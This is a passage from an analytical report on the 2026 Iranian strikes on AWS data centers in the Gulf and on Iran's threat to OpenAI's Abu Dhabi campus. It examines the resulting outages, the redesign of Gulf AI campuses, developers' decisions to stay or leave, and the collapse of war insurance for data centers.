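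The Guard gave several reasons for attacking Amazon. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Guard claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said Amazon supported the American military. The Guard also told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the sites' role in enemy military and intelligence work. In April it said it was retaliating for assassinations of Iranians, and called the companies "espionage" firms. According to Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026), the Guard presented the July attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, and added on Telegram that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence.

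Most of these reasons were outside Amazon's control. The company did not order the assassinations or the strikes on Darkhovin. It could have given up its military work, but that might not have helped. Iran also threatened Apple, IBM and Nvidia, which have no part in the American military's $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately, because Iranian drones can easily hit a building of that size and Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise. The evidence that the March strike in Bahrain was deliberate is weaker, because that drone landed beside the facility. The April and July announcements show that Amazon's Bahrain sites had become targets by then.

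### How a drone disables a data center

AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. At the first UAE site, the fire department shut off both the outside power supply and the generators while it fought the fire, so even servers the drone had not hit stopped. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. It warned that recovery would require repairs to the buildings and to the cooling and power systems.

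Much of this equipment is easier to hit than the chips because it stands outside. A data center turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A 20-megawatt hall gives off as much heat as 10,000 two-kilowatt household heaters, and its servers must shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. The chillers have to release this heat into the open air, so operators usually put them on the roof or beside the building. Backup diesel generators need fresh air, an exhaust and fuel, so they often stand outside as well. Fragments from an explosion can puncture a chiller or a fuel tank without reaching the servers.

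Spare machines are designed for breakdowns and help less in an attack. Suppose a site needs four chillers and has five. It can keep running if any one breaks down. But the five probably stand in a row, and a blast that damages two of them would shut the site down. The owner may then wait months for replacements, because manufacturers build large chillers and transformers to order.

Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that owners cannot do much to harden these buildings against bombs and drones. That is probably true of a direct hit by a cruise missile, but walls around the chillers and more distance between the generators could reduce the damage from a near miss like the one in Bahrain in March. Burying the site would protect it better, but the heat makes that difficult, as Hendrycks and Khoja noted.

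### Why nearby copies did not save all the data

S3, the AWS service where many customers store their files, can keep working after losing any one zone in a region, and on March 1 it did. When the second UAE zone failed, customers began to see high failure rates when saving and retrieving files. They also could not start new servers anywhere in the region, although the third zone still had power, and the control panel they use to manage their systems stopped working properly. As a result, some customers who wanted to leave the region lost the tools they needed to do so.

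AWS engineers rewrote parts of the software so that S3 could run on what remained. By March 3 customers could save new files and read them back, but they could not access many older files until AWS could repair the buildings that contained them.

A design that tolerates the loss of one zone is reasonable if zones fail by accident, but extra zones protect data from an enemy only if the enemy is unable or unwilling to attack them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is then about 0.03 percent. If an enemy causes the failures, and after hitting one zone it hits a second half of the time, the chance rises to about 1.5 percent, fifty times as high.

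The software company Kong moved a service from the UAE to neighboring Bahrain, which also proved unsafe. The service, Konnect, helps customers manage the connections between their programs. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that the company lost its UAE systems on March 1, moved to the two healthy zones in Bahrain the next day and had almost everything running again by March 3. By March 20 it was reporting problems in Bahrain. On April 2 it declared an outage of unknown length and advised customers to use its sites in the European Union, Australia, India or the United States instead.

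Customers with copies of their data on another continent could restore it there, but others may have had legal reasons not to keep copies abroad. When AWS urged customers to move to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific region, it told them to consider their "data residency requirements", the rules that oblige some organizations to store data in a particular country. RUSI argues that the strikes challenge the idea that a country gains security by keeping its data at home. Obeying a data residency rule could have caused a bank in Bahrain to lose its records if it had no second copy out of range of Iranian missiles.

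### What the damage cost

Amazon prioritized the services that customers needed to copy their data and move elsewhere. It said it was helping customers migrate and that many were already operating from other parts of the world. By September, according to AWS, most customers had re-established their operations.

Amazon confirmed to Network World that it had waived all March usage charges in both regions (*Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack*, 2026). By the end of April it had suspended billing there during repairs. The often repeated $150 million figure covers only the March waiver, and *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026) calls it an estimate. The figure excludes the later months without billing and the cost of replacing buildings and equipment, so it is a poor measure of Amazon's total loss.

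Amazon could have absorbed a much larger loss. AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, and ten times the estimated waiver would be less than 4 percent of that. Some customers fared worse in proportion to their size. A month of free service is worth little to a company that has permanently lost the only copy of its accounts, and such a company may receive no other compensation. Amazon therefore had a strong reason to move its customers quickly and keep their business, but the direct costs were too small to make it reconsider its investment in AI.

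### What the strikes can reveal about frontier labs

These were wartime strikes, and none of Iran's stated reasons for them concerned AI development. AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022 as general cloud sites for banks, governments and other businesses, and no frontier model is known to have been trained in either. More than a hundred AWS services in the UAE failed or deteriorated. Only a few of them are mainly for AI, including SageMaker, which customers use to build models, and Bedrock, which gives them access to models from companies such as Anthropic. A lab that sold its models through Bedrock could still serve Gulf customers from another region, with slightly slower responses.

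No lab had to decide whether to delay a model because of these strikes, so they offer no direct evidence on whether the danger of attack makes labs more cautious. They do show how long physical damage can last, since even with its money and engineers, Amazon had restored neither region more than six months after the first strike. If a lab lost its main training site for that long, its rivals could release a new model or two in the meantime.

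A lab would probably also find it harder to move its work than Amazon's customers did. A bank's website can run on ordinary servers, which AWS has in many countries, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of specialized chips with fast connections between them, and few sites have that many to spare. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity already is. Copies of the model weights on another continent would survive a strike, but each additional copy creates another opportunity for theft.

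These differences make Amazon's experience an imperfect guide to what a lab would do if a state attacked a site built for frontier AI. Iran has threatened one such site, OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi.

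## OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus and other Gulf partnerships

Stargate UAE, which Iran threatened, is a cluster of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi that will use 1 gigawatt of electricity when complete. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented it in May 2025 as a joint project with the chipmaker Nvidia, the cloud provider Oracle, the network equipment maker Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. The cluster costs $30 billion, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which is meant to reach 5 gigawatts.

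### Why developers went to the Gulf

A new AI data center needs chips, electricity, land and money, and the Gulf states could supply everything except the chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi campus will cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

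The UAE could also build quickly, partly because the state and the developer are closely tied. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that by December builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first 200 megawatts.

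Gulf investors also fund the labs directly. *Gulf Data Center Projects Press Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, names state-backed Gulf investors among the leading backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In July 2026, five months into the war, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals. A lab that left the Gulf might therefore offend its shareholders.

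The Commerce Department also argued that the campus could respond quickly to nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. This advantage is small, because a signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second and would make the longest of these round trips in about 0.03 seconds, while a language model often needs several seconds to write an answer. A lab could serve most Gulf customers from Europe without their noticing. Location matters much more to governments and banks that want their data to stay in the country, and the UAE hopes to connect these customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could link every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models.

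### The bargain behind the chips

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, so the UAE had to make a deal with Washington. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, and in return it got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. These terms come from *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September 11 Reuters story in The Straits Times.

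Washington also kept some control over who uses the campus. The Commerce Department said the campus's computing power was reserved for American hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, and for other approved providers. The two governments promised stricter checks on customers' identities. In 2026 the Trump administration loosened the export rules, and G42 can now buy advanced chips without seeking permission for each purchase, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

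The agreement gave OpenAI computing power in Abu Dhabi, Emirati money for its American sites and a government customer, since the UAE committed to making ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI wrote that it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the American government, and thanked President Trump for his support.

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that these terms amounted to a "loyalty test". The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained American foreign policy. To get American chips, G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment and sell their stakes in Chinese technology platforms. The American military then used AI running on commercial cloud systems in its war against Iran, and Iran concluded that data centers were fair targets. G42 was one of only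 two non-American companies on the Revolutionary Guard's target list, which the article attributes to its siding with the United States.

The first part of the argument is well supported, because Reuters describes the same bargain of chips for a break with China. The evidence that this bargain influenced Iran's choice of targets is weaker. Iran repeatedly attacked Amazon's Bahrain cloud region, which opened in 2019, years before the bargain. Iran also threatened American companies that had no part in the Abu Dhabi campus. An American data center in the Gulf would probably have been in danger even if the UAE had kept its Huawei equipment.

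The bargain matters more for how it now discourages companies from leaving. Washington tested the loyalty of the host states, but the arrangement also came to include their American partners. If OpenAI withdrew, it would disappoint the UAE and damage a deal the White House regards as its own achievement. It might also give the UAE a reason to return to Chinese suppliers. OpenAI depends on the American government for export licenses and much else, so it has a political reason to stay that would not apply to an ordinary office or warehouse.

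### Iran's threat

On April 3, 2026, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guard, published a video showing satellite images of the campus. According to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026), an on-screen message read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Zolfaghari said Iran would strike the campus if the United States carried out Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

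This form of deterrence is very different from MAIM. Iran threatened an AI campus to protect its own power and water supplies, and OpenAI could do nothing to meet the condition. Threatening a costly and famous American project gives Iran more leverage than threatening a cheap one, so the danger to the campus grows with the investment in it, whatever its computers are used for.

Events in July nearly met the condition. American forces struck the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, and the Guard chose Amazon's site in Bahrain for its retaliation. Iran may not have counted a plant that produced no electricity, or it may have found the Bahrain site easier to hit. The episode suggests that Iran treats American data centers in the region as partly interchangeable. If so, OpenAI's risk depends on which other targets Iran can reach.

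The video also revealed the campus's location, which the partners had not made public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the right place, near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war. The campus may benefit from the base's air defenses, but a missile or drone that misses the base could hit the campus. An enemy may also suspect from the location alone that the campus works with the American military.

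### The redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI building plans soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors. By September they were revising the design of the 5-gigawatt campus, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. The first phase, which contains Stargate UAE, would go ahead at its original site with some changes to protect it from air attack. The later phases would probably be spread across several sites around the country.

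The sources were more certain about some measures than others.

| Measure | Status in September 2026 | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites for the later phases | Likely, according to four people | The remaining capacity if one site fails | Each site by itself |
| Drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming | Part of the redesign, according to three people | Buildings and outdoor equipment alike | Anything that a large salvo or a fast missile gets past |
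| Underground buildings | Under consideration | Chips and stored data | Cooling equipment, generators, power lines |
| Mountain sites for military and other highly sensitive data | Under consideration, according to two people | That data, even from heavy weapons | Power and network connections |
| Blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling | Likely, according to one person | Equipment near an explosion | Whatever takes a direct hit |

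Spreading the capacity across separate sites helps most with equipment that a whole campus shares. A single drone could stop every hall on a 10-square-mile campus by hitting the main electrical substation, whereas hitting one hall would leave the others standing. With ten separate sites of 500 megawatts each, an attacker would have to destroy ten substations to do the same damage. OpenAI would lose little by spreading out, because even a 200-megawatt site can power about 100,000 chips (at roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling), enough for a large training run.

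Having more sites makes air defense harder, though. An interceptor can protect only a limited area, so one group of launchers might cover a single campus, but ten sites would need ten groups. Cities, airports and military bases also needed interceptors. Georgia Tech researcher Dennis Murphy, quoted in Small Wars Journal, described commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without dedicated air defenses. The UAE could reduce the number of extra launchers it needs by placing some new sites near targets it already defends, but those sites would then share the targets' dangers, as the campus at Al Dhafra does.

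All of the new locations would still be within range. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, and Ras Al Khaimah is much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. However, an attacker would have to penetrate much more rock.

Burying a data center also gives only limited protection, because the chillers must stay in the open, in a desert where summer air is above 40 degrees Celsius. An attack on the chillers could shut down the data center for months, although the chips would survive.

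These are government plans. UAE officials began the review, and neither OpenAI nor Oracle has said it asked for any of the measures. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had sold themselves as safe havens. He expected every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure investors. On this view, the host state pays for hardening to keep its foreign tenants.

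### What the partners say, and what delay would cost

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. The statement neither confirms nor rules out a redesign. OpenAI replied that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure and on the use of AI in the country, but did not mention the threat. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

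Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how much the changes would add to costs and construction time. By a rough calculation based on the project's average cost, the 200-megawatt first phase would cost $6 billion. If the owner expects to earn that back over five years, each month of delay costs about $100 million, and a three-month delay costs as much as a 5 percent rise in the construction bill. G42 would probably pay for extra concrete, but a delay would also hurt OpenAI, which needs the computing power. OpenAI therefore has reason to welcome hardening only if it does not delay the opening.

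The timetable has slipped by a few months at most. OpenAI had promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026 without naming a month. In December 2025, before the war, the head of an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund told Kamel that construction would be complete in the third quarter of 2026. In June the developers still expected to start operations before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Khazna, the G42 company building the site, told Bloomberg in September that it would switch on the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. Installing and testing servers usually takes time after construction ends, so the move from the third quarter to the fourth may not be a delay.

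The first 200 megawatts had apparently not opened by mid-November. A November 17 press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year".

*OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince on November 2 and signed four agreements. Under one, the government uses OpenAI's models to check permit applications against its rules, starting with food imports. The models already run in data centers inside the country, either in an early part of the campus or elsewhere. In another, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, agreed to spend five years bringing the models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use them to analyze investments.

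These agreements are better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its remark about good progress. Seven months after Iran's video, the company committed to the UAE for another five years. The work is mostly inference, or running finished models for customers, which attackers were meant to spare under the MAIM proposal. Iran has shown no interest in distinguishing inference from training. If a strike shut down a campus that did only inference, OpenAI would lose sales in the region, but its next model would not be delayed.

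OpenAI has stopped using the Stargate name for its newer projects, and Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the UAE-US AI Campus has dropped it for the first phase. This seems more likely to be part of OpenAI retiring the brand everywhere than a response to the threat of attack. A less famous name might make the site less attractive to threaten, but it could hardly hide a site that Iran had already put on a map.

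### What other developers did

Amazon is the most telling case because it had already lost data centers to Iranian attacks. On August 31, AWS said that its first Saudi region was on track to open in December 2026. AWS and Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, would also provide up to 50 megawatts in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028. *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes this as an expansion of the two companies' partnership. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026) puts Amazon's investment in the kingdom at $5.3 billion. Amazon had pledged that sum before the war, and the attacks did not stop the investment or visibly reduce it.

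Microsoft also continued with its Gulf projects. It confirmed that its Saudi Arabia East cloud region would open to customers in November 2026, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and it kept the region in the Eastern Province, on the coast facing Iran. Responsible Statecraft puts the company's commitments in the UAE at $15.2 billion. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has publicly explained how it weighed the danger, and Bloomberg found that the large American partners had made few statements of any kind.

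Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says that the war has not put it behind schedule. In late August it added capacity with the chipmaker AMD and with Cisco, according to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). In October it added 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In the same week the cloud company Nebius became the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius and the American customer both committed after the attacks on Amazon, so they knew the danger.

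Neom is a natural place to look for relocation because it is more than 1,000 kilometers from Iran, but the data center being built there was not sited in response to the war. DataVolt, a Saudi developer, signed its agreement with Neom in February 2025, a year before the war, and began construction with Humain in September at the industrial port of Oxagon. According to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), the project draws on the port's land, energy and undersea cables to Europe and Africa. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026), DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, gave energy, connectivity and geography as the reasons for building in Saudi Arabia. "Geography" could include distance from Iran, but it more likely refers to a position between three continents, since the company wants to export computing power.

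The Oxagon project has slowed considerably. The 2025 agreement was for 1.5 gigawatts by 2028, but the companies now expect only the first 100 megawatts that year. The war may have contributed, but so may the cost of the $500 billion Neom development or the supply of chips. Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, reports that DataVolt wants to sharply cut the development time of its $1 billion data center there.

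There is too little evidence on Google and xAI to support either side. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that in October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD about the Abu Dhabi campus, but talks are not a commitment. Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain in November 2025. It is unclear what Google or xAI decided after March 2026.

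### Whether the danger outweighs the power and money

One reading of these cases is that the danger will push computing capacity toward safer countries, and that the projects still going ahead reflect earlier decisions. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that the hyperscalers would probably rearrange their global data center networks as a hedge. He warned that without long-term commitments from Western companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers in it.

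The other interpretation is that electricity and capital are so scarce that developers will accept the danger. Khazna told Bloomberg that it had seen no fall in customers' demand or confidence. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the customers' conduct is mostly consistent with the claim. OpenAI scaled back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries but kept the one Iran had threatened. A large private equity firm was looking for Gulf data centers to buy and later resell at a higher price.

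An example with invented numbers shows how a developer could reasonably stay in the Gulf. Suppose a Gulf site can open a year earlier than an American one because power is available sooner, either site would be useful for five years, and a strike would shut the Gulf site for a year. If the chance of a strike is 10 percent a year, the developer expects to lose about half a year of use, less than the year it gained. The American site becomes the better choice only when the yearly risk rises above about 20 percent.

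If a strike would destroy the site permanently, the developer should leave at a much lower risk, about 9 percent a year. Burying the chips could turn a permanent loss into a temporary one and so roughly double the risk a developer would accept. The UAE's redesign may therefore do more to keep tenants than to prevent attacks. A commercial race adds to the effect, because a lab that fears falling behind values the first year of extra computing power more than the last.

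The calculation leaves out the cost of the building, which OpenAI can ignore if G42 bears it. A company that owned its Gulf data center would have to include the loss of the building and would be more inclined to leave. Amazon owns what it builds, and its new promise is cautious. It has promised 50 megawatts by 2028, which is less than 1 percent of the capacity Humain plans and small enough for Amazon to abandon without much harm.

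So far the evidence favors the second reading. No major developer is known to have canceled a Gulf project because of the attacks, and several have made new commitments. But companies do not announce campuses they decided not to plan, and data centers opening in 2026 reflect decisions made in 2024 and 2025. If the danger is driving capacity away, the first sign would be a shortage of new long-term contracts for the later phases in Abu Dhabi. An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors, which works with data center operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were going ahead at almost the same pace as before and others preferred to wait.

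## Insurance against acts of war

A developer worried about losing a building would normally insure it and build anyway. This works fairly well for fires but badly for missiles, and most of the war cover that Gulf data centers could once buy had disappeared by April 2026.

### Ordinary policies and the war exclusion

An owner insures a data center in two stages. During construction, a builders' risk policy pays for damage to the unfinished facility, and delay-in-startup cover replaces the income lost if that damage delays the opening. Most builders' risk policies cover only the building's core and shell, according to *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*, an article in the engineering magazine ENR. Once the owner and tenants install their servers, separate property policies take over, usually with business interruption cover for income lost during repairs. The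 second stage involves much more money because, according to Swiss Re, the chips can roughly double the cost of an AI campus.

Neither stage normally includes war. Simmons & Simmons' *Conflict and geopolitical instability*, a law firm's briefing, says owners can buy war cover from specialist insurers. Howden's *Data centre insurance*, a broker's list of the policies a developer might need, lists "political violence (war and terrorism)" separately. Insurers have good reason to cover war separately, because a war can damage hundreds of buildings in a week, and an insurer that had included it in every policy might be unable to pay any of the claims. A fire in one building, by contrast, rarely makes a fire in another city more likely, so premiums from many owners can pay for the few who have fires.

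Specialist war policies have their own weaknesses. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) warns that insurers may cancel cover at short notice or exclude wider areas from it. Insurers and policyholders can also dispute what counts as war. The United States has not formally declared war on Iran, and Sellers recalls in *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix* that insurers won arbitrations over the Yugoslav conflict of the 1990s by arguing that the lack of a declaration mattered. An owner with a war policy might therefore have to prove that a war took place, while an owner with only an ordinary policy would want to prove that it did not.

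Sabotage is even harder to classify. In a case brought by the drug company Merck, a New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that a standard war exclusion did not apply to a state-sponsored cyberattack. Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* says that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, has tried to address this ambiguity with model exclusion clauses. McGuireWoods expects some insurers to refuse claims where a state's involvement is alleged but unproven. For now, a lab may be more likely to recover money after the covert attacks low on MAIM's escalation ladder than after a missile strike.

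### Prices and refusals after the strikes

The best figures on the Gulf market come from Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports his estimate that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war (0.25 percent of the sum insured) and $5 million by the start of April (5 percent). If insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out, 5 percent would mean a full payout about once every 20 years. They also charge for expenses, profit and uncertainty, so they probably thought a full payout was less likely than that.

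Business Insurance's *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (2026) gives an even higher estimate, from the rating agency S&P, of 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, compared with well below 1 percent in peacetime.

The drop in available cover matters more than the price. Before the war, Peiser said, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of war cover for a single data center. By April, the most Aon could probably arrange was $100 million. In August, Egypt Independent quoted Joe Macejak of the broker Marsh as saying that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients were "thinking twice" about going ahead.

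Owners who already had war policies kept the prices fixed before the fighting, so the new prices applied mainly to new projects and renewals. This could delay the effect on companies' building plans by a year or more. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of war policies in force across the Middle East at the earlier prices. Middle East Insurance Review's *Potential regional insurance exposure of war on land estimated at US$70-80bn* (2026) reports a higher figure from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter.

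Insurers still covered some war risks. The law firm Browne Jacobson estimated insured losses from the conflict at up to $3 billion, which would be a record for this kind of insurance, but Lloyd's did not think the losses serious enough to request a special report from its members. Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion* found smaller limits and higher prices at the mid-2026 renewals, but also new insurers entering the market. The $100 million ceiling dates from the second month of the war and may have risen since.

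### Why size and storms also limit cover

Many large American campuses also lack full insurance, although no state has fired missiles at them. According to ENR, Patricia Kwan of S&P estimated that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of the value of the largest campuses, which would leave at least half uninsured. ENR's headline summary and *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) instead say that up to half is uninsured, but Kwan's words support the larger gap.

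Large data centers are hard to insure mainly because of their size. Snape reports in *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers* that a traditional data center might have needed $2 billion of cover, while a single large campus can now need $20 billion for its buildings alone. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers about $250 million for any one construction project. Covering a $20 billion campus would take about 80 insurers each offering that amount.

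Insurers no longer try to cover the full value of a data center. They base the coverage limit on the probable maximum loss, which is the largest loss that a fire or storm is likely to cause. Sedat Kunt of Marsh told ENR that a $10 billion project might start with a limit of $2.5 billion. Storms complicate the estimate because developers often choose places that have cheap land and power but also tornadoes. Swiss Re finds that around 40 percent of American data center capacity could be in areas with significant tornado activity.

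The table compares several limits with the value of a $30 billion campus.

| Type of cover | Most available for one site | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and storm, usual limits at Marsh | $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion | 5 to 12 percent |
| Fire and storm, highest estimate | $15 billion | 50 percent |
| War in the Gulf, before the conflict | $3 billion | 10 percent |
| War in the Gulf, April 2026 | $100 million | 0.3 percent |

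The $15 billion estimate is from Willis, a broker that earns money by arranging insurance and so has some reason to sound optimistic about capacity. InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026) reports Willis's view that many firms may be buying more cover than their exposure requires. That view is reasonable, since a tornado is unlikely to destroy every building on a large campus and a limit of a few billion dollars may be enough.

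War reduced the available insurance independently of the size of the data centers. The war cover available for a single Gulf data center fell by 97 percent between February and April, although the data centers had not grown. A developer in Abu Dhabi could insure only a tiny part of a site against the attacks Iran had threatened, while a developer in Texas can buy billions of dollars of cover against the most likely disasters there.

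Both problems are worse when many insured assets are close together. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) describes research by Howden which found that storm and war risks cluster in ways that separate insurance programs do not capture. In the United States, 20 locations accounted for about 80 percent of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail over ten years. Howden's example of war risk is the attack on Amazon's sites in two neighboring countries. An insurer can also have several customers at one address. Caroline St. Clair of Aon told ENR that the developer, the cloud provider and other companies at a frontier AI campus may together have more than $50 billion to insure. One salvo could lead all of them, and the owners of nearby ships and refineries, to claim at once.

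### An illustrative campus

An example with invented risks shows when the threat of attack should change where a developer builds. If an attack destroyed 40 percent of a campus worth $30 billion, about the cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, the owner would lose $12 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $120 million a year. At 5 percent, it is $600 million.

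If the owner spreads the $30 billion over five years, a gigawatt of AI computing costs $6 billion a year, not counting electricity and staff. The expected loss adds 2 percent to that cost in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

Cheap electricity could make up for a 1 percent risk. A campus that uses a gigawatt all year consumes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour saves about $88 million. A discount of 1.4 cents would offset the 1 percent risk. A 5 percent risk would require a discount of nearly 7 cents, which is most of what American factories typically pay.

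Opening early can be worth more. Over five years, the expected losses total $600 million or $3 billion, equal to five weeks or six months of the campus's costs. With a 5 percent risk, the developer should therefore choose the Gulf only if the site there opens at least six months before a safe one. Income lost during repairs would raise this threshold. Kunt said that lost rent on a large campus can almost equal the cost of construction. If lost income doubled the loss in the example, a 5 percent risk would cancel out a year's head start.

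The 40 percent figure is a guess. Some of Amazon's losses in the Gulf were permanent, but the same few drones would probably destroy a much smaller share of a campus that covers several square miles. If they destroyed 10 percent, the expected losses would fall to $30 million and $150 million a year, and few developers would move to avoid them.

Owners also differ in how well they could absorb a $12 billion loss, which averages don't show. AWS's quarterly revenue is more than three times that amount. A developer whose only asset was the campus would probably default on its loans, so lenders might refuse to finance the site even if it would be profitable on average at a 5 percent yearly risk. *Viewpoint*, an article by an S&P analyst (Delpuech, 2026), suggests that lenders may shift toward assets that owners can credibly restore after a loss. A shortage of war cover would then leave dangerous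 sites to the richest cloud providers and to state-backed companies such as G42, which can build without insurance.

War premiums give a lab a reason to move to a safer region, but not to slow its research. Insurers were pricing the danger of the region, so prices rose similarly for hotels, energy plants and data centers, according to Peiser. A lab's cloud provider would pay the same premium even if the lab halted all its research.

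### A government backstop

The government could provide the cover that private insurers do not. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recommends that the American government look for gaps in technology companies' insurance. If their policies do not cover acts of war, the government "could consider serving as a backup insurer" to keep their services running. Harding warns that without such help, the companies may reconsider the risks they take and their willingness to support the American military.

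The market figures show a clear gap, which supports the first part of this argument. Governments also have advantages as insurers against war, because they can borrow enough to pay many claims at once and their decisions affect whether a war begins.

The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when somebody else pays for the damage. Suppose the campus in the example faces a 5 percent risk in the Gulf, but building there would save its owner $200 million a year. Without insurance, the expected loss of $600 million a year would exceed the saving, so the owner would build elsewhere. With free government cover, the owner would build in the Gulf and keep the $200 million, while taxpayers would take on the expected loss. Free cover would also weaken any deterrent effect on labs, as repayment did in the race example.

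The American government tried to backstop shipping insurance during the same war. In early March 2026, President Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that finances and insures investments abroad, to offer insurance in the Gulf "at a very reasonable price". Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the DFC then announced a $20 billion program to revive traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, American insurers led by Chubb added $20 billion.

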